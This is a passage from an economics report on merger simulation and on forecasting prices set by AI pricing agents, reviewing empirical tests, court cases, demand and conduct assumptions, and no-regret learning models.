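*A Large-Scale Evaluation of Merger Simulations* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and colleagues, July 2026) is a much larger test of full simulations. It compares predicted and actual price changes for 101 mergers in consumer packaged goods, such as groceries and household products. Equitable Growth, which funded the project, described the plan as running a standard simulation on a large set of completed mergers. A standard method matters because a researcher who builds a new model for each merger has many chances to adjust it until it fits.

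The predicted price changes were typically larger than the actual ones, but the full simulations identified the mergers with large price changes better than either concentration thresholds or shortcuts that approximate a merger's effect. This is the strongest evidence so far that simulation is worth doing. It also qualifies the result for motor oil and syrup, because two mergers allow only one comparison, and a method that usually ranks mergers correctly will still get some pairs wrong.

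The finding is compatible with the results from Miller and colleagues' artificial markets, where upward pricing pressure often beat simulations that assumed the wrong demand curve. Miller and colleagues measured how far each method missed the size of the price rise, in markets that all followed Bertrand competition. The test on 101 real mergers measured how well each method picked out the large price changes, whatever the true demand curve and conduct were. Upward pricing pressure can therefore come closer to the typical price rise and still be worse at picking out unusually large ones.

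A test that reliably ranked AI agents would be useful even if every markup it predicted was wrong. A developer could use it to choose between two pricing agents, or a regulator could use it to decide which of ten to examine. Correcting the size of the forecasts would be harder. An authority can learn that simulations of grocery mergers usually predict too much by looking back at a hundred of them. No such collection of forecasts and outcomes exists for markets run by AI agents, and the correction used for grocery mergers may not apply to them.

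### The mergers missing from the record

Researchers can score a forecast only if the firms proposed the merger, the authorities allowed it, the merger went ahead, and someone later chose to study it. In another version of the enforcement study, Stillerman, Bhattacharya and Illanes call this a funnel and warn that each step changes which mergers remain.

A study's results can depend heavily on which mergers it covers. Ashenfelter and Hosken (2010), in *The Effect of Mergers on Consumer Prices*, picked five completed mergers that seemed most likely to be problematic and found that four raised prices. They presented this result as an upper bound on the effect of completed mergers, so it is not evidence that four in five mergers do harm. Weinberg and Hosken's motor oil and syrup mergers come from the same research. Data also limit the choice. Many early retrospectives covered airlines, banks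 and hospitals because regulation had made their prices public. To avoid choosing by hand, Bhattacharya and colleagues included every deal above $280 million in which the two companies sold competing consumer goods through the shops in their data.

The authorities' decisions are harder to correct for. They block few mergers, but those are the ones they expected to do the most harm, so there are fewest outcomes to compare with forecasts where a forecast matters most. Hovenkamp (2026), in *Antitrust and Mergers*, puts the number of US mergers at 15,000 to 25,000 a year, of which the authorities challenge fewer than 1%. In fiscal year 2024 the FTC challenged 18 and the Department of Justice 14.

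This can make simulations look worse than they are. Suppose that simulations predict a 10% price rise for each of two mergers. Investigators learn that a new competitor is about to enter one of the markets, so they allow that merger and block the other. Prices stay flat in the market with the new competitor, and the simulation appears to have missed by 10 percentage points. The prediction for the other merger may have been right, but it can't be checked because that merger was blocked. Some of the over-prediction in the 101 mergers could have arisen this way.

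The bias can also go in the other direction. If an authority relies heavily on simulations, it will allow mergers with low forecasts, including those whose forecasts are low by mistake. Under-predictions will then be too common among completed mergers. A researcher can't tell which bias is larger without knowing how much the authority relied on the simulation and what else it had learned, and the public record often leaves this out.

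Firms' decisions about which mergers to propose add a further distortion. *Proposed Mergers Where Efficiencies Are Needed Most Might Be the Least Likely* (Metcalfe, Sollaci and Syverson, 2026) shows that proposed mergers with more market power tend to bring smaller cost savings, even if the two are unrelated among all possible mergers. Suppose, for example, that market power and cost savings are each worth either $10 million or nothing to the merging firms, and that all four combinations are equally common. If firms propose every merger worth at least $10 million, they leave out only those with neither benefit. All the proposed mergers without market power then bring savings, but only half of those with market power do.

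A simulation that ignores cost savings will therefore look better at ranking proposed mergers than at ranking all possible ones. A proposed merger that it predicts will do little harm almost certainly brings savings, which push prices down further and widen the gap between harmless and harmful mergers. Making firms clear a higher bar before they propose a merger does not help, since Metcalfe and his co-authors find that it would strengthen the link between market power and small savings.

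Tests of AI agents could have the same problem. If developers deploy only the agents that behave well in a simulated market, they will find out if any of those agents behave badly in the real one, but never whether the agents they rejected would have behaved well.

### What agencies and courts do with a simulation

Merger simulation came partly from the US antitrust agencies, and *Organizational Form and Enforcement Innovation* (Froeb, Kobayashi and Yun, 2023) lists it among the agencies' prominent innovations in antitrust economics. Budzinski and Noskova write in ProMarket that authorities and courts used simulations more and more until the mid-2010s, after which their use levelled off or fell.

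They blame the legal process more than the method. Suppose the government's economist predicts a price rise of 8%, and the companies' economist changes a few inputs and gets 3%. Both models predict higher prices, but the exact figures suggest more precision than the models have, so the disagreement makes both look unreliable. A judge who can't tell which model is better has a reason to rule against the side with the burden of proof, which in a US merger challenge is usually the government. Better computers may not help, since a more complex model is harder for a judge to assess.

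Judges have accepted simulations when other evidence supported the same conclusion. In 2011 the Department of Justice sued to stop H&R Block, which sells tax preparation software, from buying its cheaper rival TaxACT. The government's economist simulated the merger and predicted higher prices. Judge Beryl Howell found the simulation imprecise but of some value as evidence. She blocked the deal, relying also on the market's high concentration and the companies' own documents.

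In the case against Oracle's purchase of PeopleSoft, another maker of business software, the government's economist simulated the merger using market shares. He had calculated those shares on the assumption that only three suppliers could serve large companies with complex needs. In 2004 Judge Vaughn Walker ruled that the government had not proved the market was that narrow. He therefore found the simulation unreliable and allowed the deal.

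AT&T's purchase of Time Warner raised a different problem, because Time Warner sold television channels to distributors, including AT&T's rivals, and was not mainly a competitor of AT&T. The government's economist, Carl Shapiro, modelled how Time Warner and the distributors would bargain over fees, and predicted that the merger would raise television bills by about 27 cents per subscriber a month. In 2018 Judge Richard Leon rejected the model. He found too little support for several inputs, including the fraction of subscribers who would leave a distributor that lost the channels. He also objected that the model left out an offer by Time Warner's Turner division to settle fee disputes by arbitration without cutting off the channels.

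None of the three judges ruled that simulation is unsound in principle. Walker and Leon objected to particular inputs, and a forecast about AI agents would be open to similar objections. A company could argue that the simulated market left out important competitors, or that its agent had since been updated or given new safeguards.

US judges have been sceptical of economists' evidence more generally. *The Future of Economics in Merger Trials* (Hatzitaskos, Meyer and Nevo, 2022) examines five merger challenges that failed in court. In four of them, the judge criticised or rejected the evidence of the economists who testified against the merger. The fifth, over T-Mobile's merger with Sprint, was decided more on other matters. By contrast, courts routinely cite concentration thresholds (Wohlleben, 2025, *The Structural Presumption*). The thresholds get more weight than full simulations even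 though, in the test on 101 mergers, they were worse at finding the harmful ones. One reason may be that a judge can quickly check the arithmetic of a concentration index.

The European Commission reviews large mergers itself, and companies can challenge its decisions in court. In 2000 it commissioned a simulation of Volvo's bid for Scania, another truck maker. Volvo's side disputed the results, and the Commission blocked the deal without relying on them. *Not All Simulations Are Alike* (Andrews and Ormosi, 2026) reviewed 22 simulation models cited in 16 Commission decisions up to 2018, starting with this one. It found that the Commission and the merging companies increasingly disagreed about how to build the models. The companies' simulations did not consistently predict smaller price rises than the Commission's, although smaller rises would have helped their case.

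The method of estimating demand mattered more. Models that estimated demand statistically generally predicted smaller price rises than models that calibrated it from a few figures. When both sides used statistical estimates, their predictions tended to converge. Andrews and Ormosi see this as a reason to trust simulations more. The convergence suggests that the result depends less on who is paying for the model than critics fear. But agreement between two models is weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement with actual prices, especially if both models assume that firms compete in the same way.

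Retrospective studies of mergers may have influenced enforcement more than simulations have. By the early 2000s the US agencies had largely stopped challenging hospital mergers because they expected to lose in court. The FTC then studied completed hospital mergers, partly to gather evidence for new cases. It won two federal injunctions in hospital cases between 1997 and 2007, and thirteen between 2008 and 2018. The FTC says it cannot measure precisely how much the studies contributed to this increase, though its chairman at the time called them critical.

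### The price rise at which US agencies act

US agencies do not publish a threshold for how large an expected price rise must be before they challenge a merger. It can't be inferred from the average effect of completed mergers, because most mergers fall far below it. The largest price rise among the mergers they allowed doesn't identify it either, because the agencies can't predict price changes perfectly and so let through some mergers they would have wanted to stop.

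Bhattacharya and colleagues built these mistakes into a model of the agencies' decisions. In the model, an agency receives an imperfect signal of how much a merger will raise prices. It combines the signal with what it knows about mergers in general and acts if it expects a rise above a threshold. The researchers collected the agencies' actual decisions from public case filings and estimated the price changes after completed mergers. They then looked for the threshold and the amount of error in the signal that best explained both the decisions and the price changes. According to a summary by the Kogod School of Business, where Stillerman teaches, the study covers 47 large deals in 129 product markets between 2006 and 2017.

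The agencies acted as if they had a threshold, challenging mergers that they expected to raise prices by more than 4.8% to 6.3%. The researchers inferred this threshold from the agencies' decisions, and the agencies may never have calculated one. The estimate also depends on the data and the model, since a December 2023 version of the study put it at 8% to 9%. The researchers conclude that a lower threshold would reduce prices and rarely block a merger that lowers them, but would give the agencies much more work.

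The threshold applies to what an agency expects after weighing all its evidence, so a simulated price rise of 6% would not be enough by itself. Suppose that mergers leave prices unchanged on average, and that their true effects and the forecast errors each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. An agency that sees a forecast of 10% should expect a rise of only 5%, because part of a forecast that far from the average is probably error. If the errors had a standard deviation of 9 points, the agency would need a forecast of about 21% to expect a rise of 5%.

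## Which assumptions drive the prediction

The simulated merger of sellers 1 and 2 produced a price rise of 12.5%. That figure depends on assumptions about demand, costs and conduct that another analyst could have made differently. Retrospective studies seldom show which assumption made a forecast wrong, because nobody knows the true demand curve or conduct in a real market. Monte Carlo studies, which are experiments on randomly drawn artificial markets, can show this because the researchers set the demand and costs themselves.

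### The curvature of demand

*Pass-Through and the Prediction of Merger Price Effects* (Miller, Remer and colleagues, 2015) simulated a merger in each of 3,000 four-seller markets under four demand curves. Within each market, the curves matched on everything an analyst could measure beforehand (prices, market shares and buyers' response to a small price change) and differed only in curvature. The median price rise was 8% with straight-line demand, 9% with logit, 18% with almost ideal demand and 30% with log-linear demand.

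The prediction for the three-seller market is just as sensitive to the assumed demand curve. Switching from logit to linear demand, while keeping the response to a small price change the same, increases the predicted rise from 12.5% to 16%. With log-linear demand, the predicted rise is 52%.

Errors of this size would change which mergers an authority blocks. Suppose it wants to stop every merger that raises prices by more than 10%. When true demand followed the "almost ideal" demand system and the analyst assumed linear demand, the forecast would have wrongly cleared 32% of all the mergers in the experiment. When true demand was linear and the analyst assumed log-linear demand, the forecast would have wrongly flagged 42% of them.

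Measuring more precisely how buyers respond to small price changes does not fix the error from assuming the wrong demand curve. In their experiment on upward pricing pressure, Miller and colleagues also ran simulations with the right curve but badly measured price sensitivity. With almost ideal demand, the typical error was 3.1 percentage points even at 80% noise, the highest level they tried. Simulations with perfect measurements and the wrong curve were off by 4.9 to 6.6 points.

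A record of how prices reacted to past changes in cost can help identify the demand curve. Pass-through is how much a seller raises its price when its own cost rises by a dollar. In the 2015 experiment, it was typically 53 cents with straight-line demand, 80 cents with logit, $1.19 with almost ideal demand and $1.87 with log-linear demand. A formula that used exact pass-through figures was more accurate than simulations with a wrong curve in more than nine out of ten mergers. When the figures were very noisy, Miller and colleagues got better results by using them only to choose among the demand curves and then simulating as usual.

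The choice of demand curve matters more the further prices move from those in the data. *A Daubert Discipline for Merger Simulation* (Werden, Froeb and Scheffman, 2004) draws four demand curves that agree at a competitive price of 4, where a 1% price rise loses 2% of sales. A single owner of the whole market would charge 5 if demand is a straight line and 8 if a 1% price rise loses 2% of sales at every price. Most mergers change prices modestly, but AI agents that learned to collude could raise them much further, to levels at which nobody has seen how buyers behave.

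Werden and his co-authors point out that an analyst can avoid the problem by asking instead how large a cost saving would keep prices unchanged. The answer depends only on buyers' behaviour at today's prices, so the earlier figure of about 34% for the three-seller market holds whichever of the four curves is right.

### Goods outside the model

Analysts often have to guess how many people choose the outside option, as Nevo did for cereal. In the three-seller market, only 2.6% of shoppers buy nothing. If the true figure is 20% and the model is recalibrated to the same price and markup, it predicts that the merger will raise the price by about 8% instead of 12.5%. The price under perfect collusion among all three sellers changes more, from 2.00 to 1.65, because a cartel gains less from a high price when more shoppers are ready to leave. A forecast about collusion among AI agents therefore depends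 even more on this guess than a merger forecast does.

Werden and colleagues give an example from 2000, when the long-distance telephone companies WorldCom and Sprint planned to merge. Economists on the case had trouble measuring demand, partly because calling plans were complicated and many customers stayed on old ones. Werden and his colleagues recalculated the predicted price rise under a range of plausible assumptions about how much less households would call if every company raised its price, and how many customers WorldCom would lose if it alone did so. Averaged over the industry, the predicted rise ranged from 0.4% to 1.2%. The highest forecast was three times the lowest, but the range was still useful because even the highest forecast was small.

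### Changes in cost

Cost savings from a merger have two opposite effects on the pressure to raise prices. In the three-seller market, the upward pricing pressure on product 1 was 0.178. If the merger cuts the cost of product 1 by 0.10, the pressure falls by the same amount, to 0.078. But if it also cuts the cost of product 2 by 0.10, the firm loses more profit on every sale that product 1 takes from product 2. This adds 0.048 to the pressure, bringing it to 0.126.

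Dutra and Sabarwal (2020), in *Antitrust analysis with upward pricing pressure and cost efficiencies*, derived a formula that includes both effects and tested it on 40,000 simulated mergers, 5,000 for each of eight combinations of demand and cost. When they also used information on pass-through, the median forecast was within 3% of the true post-merger price in seven of the eight combinations. The formula used the true cost savings, so the experiment measures the value of knowing them. An authority that must rely on the merging firms' own estimates would do worse.

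### Several simplifications at once

A working model usually simplifies many things at once. Balan and Brand (2018), in *Simulating Hospital Merger Simulations*, tested whether this matters for hospitals, where insurers negotiate prices and patients mostly do not see them. They built a detailed model in which hospitals bargain with insurers, insurers compete on premiums, and employers and individuals choose insurers before anyone knows who will fall ill. They used it to calculate the true effect of every possible merger between two hospital systems. Then they gave three simpler forecasting methods only the data an investigator would have.

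One method, based on patients' willingness to pay for access to a hospital, predicted price rises that were on average 15% too small, so it would forecast a true rise of 5% as about 4.25%. A refined version predicted rises that were 14% too large. Upward pricing pressure was less consistent. It overstated true rises of about 5% by 35% of their size and understated true rises of about 15% by 13% of their size.

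These errors are mild compared with those from a wrong demand curve, and Balan and Brand conclude that all three methods work reasonably well. They add that the result matters only if their detailed model resembles real hospital markets. The simpler methods also had an important advantage, because all three correctly account for the bargaining between hospitals and insurers in the artificial markets. Like the experiments of Miller and colleagues, this one therefore provides little evidence about how badly a forecast fails when the analyst is wrong about conduct.

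### Conduct

Suppose each seller sets its price to maximise its own profit plus *k* times its rivals' profits. Varying *k* can then represent a range of conduct. When *k* is 0, this is Bertrand competition, and when *k* is 1, the sellers behave as if they had a single owner. The value of *k* need not describe anyone's motives, because a seller that keeps its price up for fear of retaliation can look, from outside, like one that cares about its rivals' profits.

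With three identical sellers and logit demand, the first-order condition gives this markup:

*p* − *c* = μ ÷ [1 − (1 + 2*k*)*s*]

As before, μ is 0.25 and each product costs 1 to supply. The price and the share *s* have to fit each other, so the analyst solves for both together:

| Weight on rivals' profits (*k*) | Price | Change from *k* = 0 | Each seller's share | Shoppers who buy nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
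| 0 | 1.370 | – | 32.5% | 2.6% |
| 0.25 | 1.481 | +8% | 32.0% | 4.0% |
| 0.5 | 1.651 | +20% | 30.8% | 7.6% |
| 0.75 | 1.848 | +35% | 28.2% | 15.4% |
| 1 | 2.000 | +46% | 25.0% | 25.0% |

Moving from no weight to half weight raises the price by more than the merger did, with no change in ownership, tastes or costs.

An analyst who tries to estimate *k* from market data faces an identification problem, because different combinations of *k* and cost can fit the same data equally well. Suppose the analyst has estimated demand correctly and sees a price of 1.370 and shares of 0.325, but has no cost records. If *k* is 0, the formula gives a markup of 0.370 and a cost of 1.00. If *k* is 0.5, it gives a markup of 0.713 and a cost of about 0.66. The same price could therefore come from fully competitive sellers with higher costs or partly cooperative sellers with lower costs.

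The data rule out *k* = 1, which would require an impossible cost of about −8.2, but every value of *k* up to about 0.76 implies a positive cost. Accounting records can narrow the range, provided the analyst estimated demand separately. But an analyst who used a recorded markup of 0.370 to calibrate demand, as in the original example, could fit *k* = 0.5 just as well by setting μ to 0.13.

A wrong assumption about conduct causes a moderate error in a merger forecast. With a cost of 1.00 and *k* = 0, the merged firm's price rises by 12.5%. With a cost of 0.66 and a weight of 0.5 between separate owners, it rises by 15.7%. The analyst uses the same conduct assumption to infer costs and to predict the new prices, so the mistakes partly cancel.

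They do not cancel when AI agents take over pricing, because conduct changes. Suppose testing has established that the agents will compete fully, with *k* at 0. If the human sellers were already competing fully, the cost is 1.00 and the price stays at 1.370. If they were giving each other half weight, the cost is 0.66 and the agents will lower the price by 25%, to about 1.03. So the analyst needs to know how the people behaved as well as how the agents will. Prices observed after deployment may not show whether conduct changed, because if agents raised *k* from 0 to 0.5 and also cut costs by 34%, the price would stay the same.

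An analyst can also confuse conduct with the curvature of demand. If every seller's cost rises by 10 cents, the price rises by 9.8 cents in the competitive version of this market and 8.6 cents in the half-weight version. An analyst who assumed competition and saw the smaller rise might conclude that the demand curve was wrong.

### Learning conduct from data

Comparing markets can help separate the two explanations. Suppose the same firms, except seller 3, also sell in a second town with the same costs, tastes and *k*. The price there would be 1.473 if cost is 1.00 and *k* = 0, and 1.498 if cost is 0.66 and *k* = 0.5. The gap is small, but an analyst with data on hundreds of towns and good measures of cost might detect it.

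Chiang and colleagues turn this idea into a method that does not require the analyst to pick a form of conduct. They treat price as an unknown function of market shares, buyers' price sensitivity, measurable costs and ownership, plus a leftover for unrecorded costs. A neural network, a flexible function fitted by computer, learns the pricing function. A second network searches the leftovers for any link to things that affect demand but not cost, such as the features of rival products. Such a link would mean that the pricing function was still attributing effects of demand to cost, so training adjusts the first network until any link the second can find is as weak as possible. The analyst then changes the ownership and solves for the new prices in the usual way.

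The first tests used artificial markets. In one set, the sellers gave each other's profits a weight of 0.75. Forecasts that assumed Bertrand competition had a mean squared error of 15.2, compared with 0.24 for the learned pricing function. When the sellers did follow Bertrand competition, the learned function was almost as accurate, with an error of 0.27, while a forecast that wrongly assumed monopoly had an error of 26.3.

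They then tried it on the 2013 merger of American Airlines and US Airways, using ticket data from 2005 to 2019 for routes on which three airlines became two. Werden and colleagues had considered merger simulation ill suited to airlines because none of the usual models of competition explains air fares well. That makes the industry a reasonable test of learning conduct instead of assuming it.

| | Standard simulation (Bertrand) | Learned conduct | Estimated from actual fares |
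|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error of predicted fares | 366 | 67 | – |
| Average predicted rise | 6.66% | 2.16% | 2.92% |
| Median predicted rise | 1.45% | 2.05% | – |

The errors correspond to typical misses of about $19 and $8, on fares mostly between $100 and $300. Much of the standard model's error came from a few routes where the third airline was tiny. The model treated these routes as near-monopolies after the merger and predicted fare rises of up to 40%, which did not happen. On the typical route, its forecast was too low.

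This is one merger in one industry, and the researchers present it as an illustration. The method can also understate its uncertainty. In a check on a single product in an artificial market with a weight of 0.75, the true price was about 17.4, but the method estimated 15.6, with a range of 15.3 to 15.8. For a product in a Bertrand market, the range included the true price. If the method is overconfident mainly when sellers are not competing, that is a serious weakness for anyone worried about collusion.

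Chiang and colleagues warn that their approach may be unreliable for mergers that create market structures unlike any in the data. It can extend slightly beyond its data, since a version trained only on artificial markets with three sellers still predicted prices well after two of them merged. But a market that AI agents have just entered differs from the earlier data in how sellers set prices, which is what the network is meant to learn. The earlier data covers only human sellers, and data on the agents' conduct will not exist until they have traded somewhere.

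### One equilibrium or many

The airline method also assumes that the same conditions always lead to the same prices, either because there is only one equilibrium or because sellers always end up in the same one. Harrington's booksellers, who could settle on low prices or on high ones, would break this assumption. A learning program might also break it if the prices it reached depended on its random starting point.

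*Robust Multi-agent Counterfactual Prediction* (Peysakhovich, Kroer and Lerer, 2019) calculates a range instead of a single answer. It assumes that each participant may fall short of its best possible result by up to a small amount, ε. Many outcomes fit this assumption, so the analyst picks a quantity of interest, such as an auctioneer's revenue, and finds its lowest and highest values among them. The same ε covers both participants' mistakes and small errors in the analyst's description of what participants want.

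A tiny departure from perfect play can make a revenue forecast nearly useless. The paper's main example is an auction with two bidders, who each value the item between 0 and 1. The higher bidder wins and pays its own bid, so in equilibrium each bids half its value and the auctioneer expects about 0.33. A bidder who bids 0.14 less than this loses only 0.01 on average, which the paper equates with a 4% mistake. But if both bidders do this, revenue falls by about 0.14. The analyst will already have made a similar error when estimating the bidders' values from their past bids.

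This is because profit changes very little near its peak, so a participant can move far from its best choice and lose almost no profit. The same is true in the three-seller market. Suppose the cost is known to be 1 and each seller may earn up to 4% less than it could by changing its own price. Then the common price could be anywhere from about 1.26 to 1.52. The top of that range is close to the 1.541 that the merged firm would charge, even though nobody has merged or colluded.

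The researchers also show that the identification problem affects counterfactuals outside pricing. The Boston mechanism for assigning school places fills as many first choices as it can before moving to second choices, so some pupils list a safer school first. An analyst who sees only the lists cannot tell these pupils from others who prefer that school. In a small example with three pupils, a switch to a lottery that rewards honesty might raise the share of honest lists by 26% or leave it unchanged. The forecast for the opposite switch is much more precise, because lists submitted under the lottery reveal what pupils want.

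Calculating the ranges exactly is computationally intractable in general, so Peysakhovich and colleagues use a procedure in which simulated participants repeatedly adjust to one another. The procedure may stop at an outcome that is only locally the worst or the best, in which case the reported range is too narrow. The ranges also leave out deliberate cooperation when ε is small. At the fully collusive price of 2.00, each seller earns a third less than it could by undercutting the others once, so an allowance of 4% excludes that outcome. An allowance large enough to include it would also include almost any other outcome. The method is therefore better suited to agents that make mistakes than to agents that have learned to punish undercutting.

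### Justify each choice or vary it

Angrist and Pischke criticise structural modelling mainly for this sensitivity. A merger simulation, for example, depends on a long chain of assumptions about buyers and sellers, and a reader who doubts one of them often cannot tell how the answer would change without it. Angrist and Pischke would rather learn about mergers directly, by comparing prices before and after past mergers.

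Nevo and Whinston replied that past mergers involved other products and other rivals, so an analyst has to decide which of them resemble the new case and how to adjust for the differences. A model makes these decisions explicit. Nevo also argues, in slides for an FTC conference, that measurements of past mergers become a model once an analyst uses them to predict future ones. Keane, in *Structural vs. Atheoretic Approaches to Econometrics*, calls the choice between the two approaches a false dichotomy because all statistical work in economics relies heavily on prior assumptions.

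The reply argues persuasively that a model is needed, especially for AI agents, which have few precedents. But it does not show that any particular model is accurate, and the weaknesses that Angrist and Pischke describe remain.

To address those weaknesses, Werden and colleagues propose that modellers either justify each choice that is likely to matter or calculate how the forecast changes under other choices. The group, which included two senior economists at the US antitrust agencies, based this rule on *Daubert*, the 1993 Supreme Court decision that requires judges to check whether expert evidence is reliable.

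Justifying a model usually means showing that it explains the past. If the model implies that a product has a negative cost, for instance, it is wrong about how that product's seller sets prices. In one case, boat builders sued Brunswick, an engine maker, over its sales practices. The builders' economist used a model in which Brunswick would have had half the market without those practices, but it had held three-quarters of the market before it started them. An appeals court threw out the damages.

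When nobody can justify an assumption from the facts, such as the curvature of demand, the analyst should report results for several versions or use the version least favourable to the side presenting the analysis. For example, a government trying to block a merger would use logit or straight-line demand, which usually predict smaller price rises. Similarly, a developer who wants to show that its pricing agent is harmless should assume the demand curve and outside option that make collusion look worst.

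For AI agents, the rule is hardest to apply to conduct. Werden and his co-authors think it may be impossible to vary the model of competition in any useful way, so the analyst must justify the model solidly by its fit with past prices. New agents have no past prices, so the analyst has to vary conduct after all, for example by moving *k* from 0 to 1. In the three-seller market, the forecast then ranges from 1.370 to 2.000 even when costs and demand are known exactly, and only evidence about how the agents themselves choose prices can narrow that range.

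## Modelling an AI agent's decisions in place of a firm's

To forecast prices in the three-seller market, the analyst needs a rule that gives each agent's price in any situation it might face. For human sellers, analysts usually take that rule from the Bertrand model of competition. For AI agents, the analyst could assume that each agent maximises profit, as its owner told it to. A weaker assumption is that each agent learns from experience well enough that, in the long run, no single fixed price would have earned it more on average. The analyst could also assume very little and fit a statistical model to the agent's recorded choices.

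### Assuming that the agent maximises profit

Assuming that the agent maximises the seller's profit is the easiest option, because the analyst can keep the first-order conditions from merger simulation and needs no data on the agent. The assumption is also plausible, since a seller would replace an agent that kept missing profitable prices. But it requires that the agent can find the best price and that its preferences are stable enough for it to count as maximising anything.

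Early language models often could not find the best price. Hadfield and Koh cite a 2024 test of economic reasoning in strategic settings, in which the top model, GPT-4 Turbo, scored only 33% better than guessing. In a 2025 test, almost every model barely beat guessing on profit-maximisation problems. These results are now out of date. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Kader and Lee, 2024) compared three standard models with three reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. In three classic games, the reasoning models often matched or beat human players.

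The evidence on preferences is mixed. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) asked twelve models to choose between investments that differed in average return and in risk. A language model gives every possible next word a score and turns the scores into probabilities with the same formula as logit demand, except that a setting called temperature replaces the differentiation parameter μ. Economists have to infer the equivalent scores for shoppers from market shares, but anyone can read a model's scores directly if its developer has published its internal numbers. Buchanan and Foster read the scores of seven models this way and estimated those of the other five from repeated answers.

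No model preferred an investment with a lower return and more risk, and the models' choices rarely formed a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. But most models strongly favoured one label when the two investments were identical. Adding a third, clearly worse investment also changed how strongly a model preferred one of the original two, though this mattered only when the model was nearly indifferent between them.

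A pricing agent may often be nearly indifferent between prices, because a seller can set a price far from its best one and lose almost no profit, as in the three-seller market. Irrelevant details could therefore change the agent's price a lot. However, Buchanan and Foster made each model answer with a single letter and no reasoning, so an agent that calculates before it sets a price may be less affected by such details.

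All twelve models avoided risk, but the strength of this preference varied by a factor of nearly four. Buchanan and Foster describe it with the formula

value = *m* − β(*v*² + *m*²)

where *m* is the average return in per cent, *v* is its standard deviation and β measures the dislike of risk. Suppose one investment returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and another returns 12% with a standard deviation of 30%. With the lowest estimated β, 0.0031, the values are 4.6 and 8.8, so the model takes the riskier investment. With the highest, 0.0114, they are 3.6 and 0.1, so the model takes the safer one. A seller who tells an agent to maximise profit may not say how much risk to accept, and the model's default then decides. The seller can change that default. Buchanan and Foster gave one small model further training towards two chosen values of β, and its choices matched both closely.

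Other studies found that models' answers depend too much on how a question is worded. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) tested 82 models on two logically equivalent versions of a voting problem. The models chose one of the options 4.3% of the time in one version and 68.8% in the other. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) also found large inconsistencies that depended on how the researchers asked the question. By contrast, *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) describes earlier work in which models gave consistent answers 97% of the time when researchers reversed the order of the options.

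*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* points out that people are inconsistent too. Merger simulation assumes that managers maximise profit, and it still identified the mergers with large price changes better than simpler methods did. Unstable preferences alone therefore do not rule out making the same assumption about AI agents.

A more serious problem is that even a perfect profit maximiser does not have a single predictable price. Suppose two sellers can each price high or low, and each earns the following profit per period:

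| | Rival prices low | Rival prices high |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller prices low** | 6 | 12 |
| **Seller prices high** | 3 | 10 |

An agent that maximises the current period's profit always prices low. If both agents instead maximise long-run profit and follow the rule from Harrington's bookshop story, pricing high only if both did so last time, an agent that undercuts gains 2 once and then loses 4 in every later period. High prices last if each agent weights the next period's profit at least a third as much as the current period's. Each seller's forecast profit is then 10 rather than 6, although both forecasts assume that the agents maximise profit.

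The forecast therefore depends on how patient the agent is, which can depend on how the choice is worded. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) gave 30 models choices between short-term and long-term options in eight different framings. Some models' choices shifted by more than 20 percentage points between framings, while others barely changed. Assuming that agents maximise each period's profit gives an analyst a useful competitive benchmark, but it rules out collusion from the start.

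### Assuming only that regret vanishes

Regret is how much more an agent would have earned on average from the best single fixed action, holding the others' past actions as they were. For a seller that has set prices for *N* periods, it is

*R* = maxₐ (1/*N*) Σₙ π(*a*, *r*ₙ) − (1/*N*) Σₙ π(*a*ₙ, *r*ₙ)

Here *a*ₙ is the seller's price in period *n*, *r*ₙ is its rival's price and π is the seller's profit. The first term is the average profit from the best fixed price *a*, and the second is the average profit the seller actually earned.

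Suppose the rival in the two-price game prices high, high, low and low over four periods, while the seller prices high, low, high and low. The seller earns 10, 12, 3 and 6, an average of 7.75. Pricing low every time would have earned 12, 12, 6 and 6, an average of 9, so the seller's regret is 1.25 per period. Regret vanishes if this per-period amount approaches zero as the number of periods grows.

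Many learning algorithms guarantee this. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) describes one called exponential weights. It starts with the same weight on every price. After each round, it raises each price's weight according to the profit that price would have earned, then picks the next price at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights. With *k* prices and profits between 0 and *h*, its expected regret per round after *n* rounds is at most 2*h*√(ln *k* ÷ *n*), whatever the rival does. In the two-price game, this limit is about 0.2 after 10,000 rounds.

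An analyst who assumes vanishing regret does not need to know which of these algorithms a seller uses, or what the seller knows about its rivals. But only algorithms designed to have vanishing regret are guaranteed to have it. A language model instructed to set prices has no such guarantee, so the analyst would have to check its regret from its record.

If every seller's regret vanishes, the pattern of prices approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. To see what this means, imagine a mediator who draws a price for every seller from a known probability distribution, which may link the sellers' prices. Before the draw, each seller can promise to charge whatever price the mediator gives it, or choose one fixed price instead. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no seller gains by choosing a fixed price. In symbols, for every seller *i* and every fixed price *a*,

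Σₚ σ(*p*) πᵢ(*p*) ≥ Σₚ σ(*p*) πᵢ(*a*, *p*₋ᵢ)

where *p* is a list of all the sellers' prices, σ(*p*) is its probability and *p*₋ᵢ is the same list without seller *i*'s price. No real mediator is necessary. If σ is the fraction of past periods in which each list of prices occurred, the inequality says exactly that no seller has any regret.

Every Nash equilibrium meets this condition, but so do many other patterns, including some in which prices cycle forever. The analyst can therefore use the condition for agents whose prices never settle. Because so many patterns meet it, the forecast is usually a range.

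### Estimating the costs of used-phone sellers

Lomys and Magnolfi (2024), in *Estimation of Games under No Regret*, use vanishing regret to infer costs from prices. In merger simulation, the analyst finds the cost at which the observed price is the most profitable. Lomys and Magnolfi instead find every distribution of costs under which the observed prices would leave sellers with almost no regret.

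In their model, each seller's cost varies from period to period and only that seller sees it, so they require regret to vanish separately at each level of cost. They prove that this happens exactly when the pattern of prices and costs approaches a Bayes coarse correlated equilibrium, a version of the same condition for sellers with private information. The researcher then tests possible cost distributions and keeps those that could have produced the observed prices. Because sellers may still be learning, the researcher allows a little regret and sets the amount using known results on how fast such algorithms learn.

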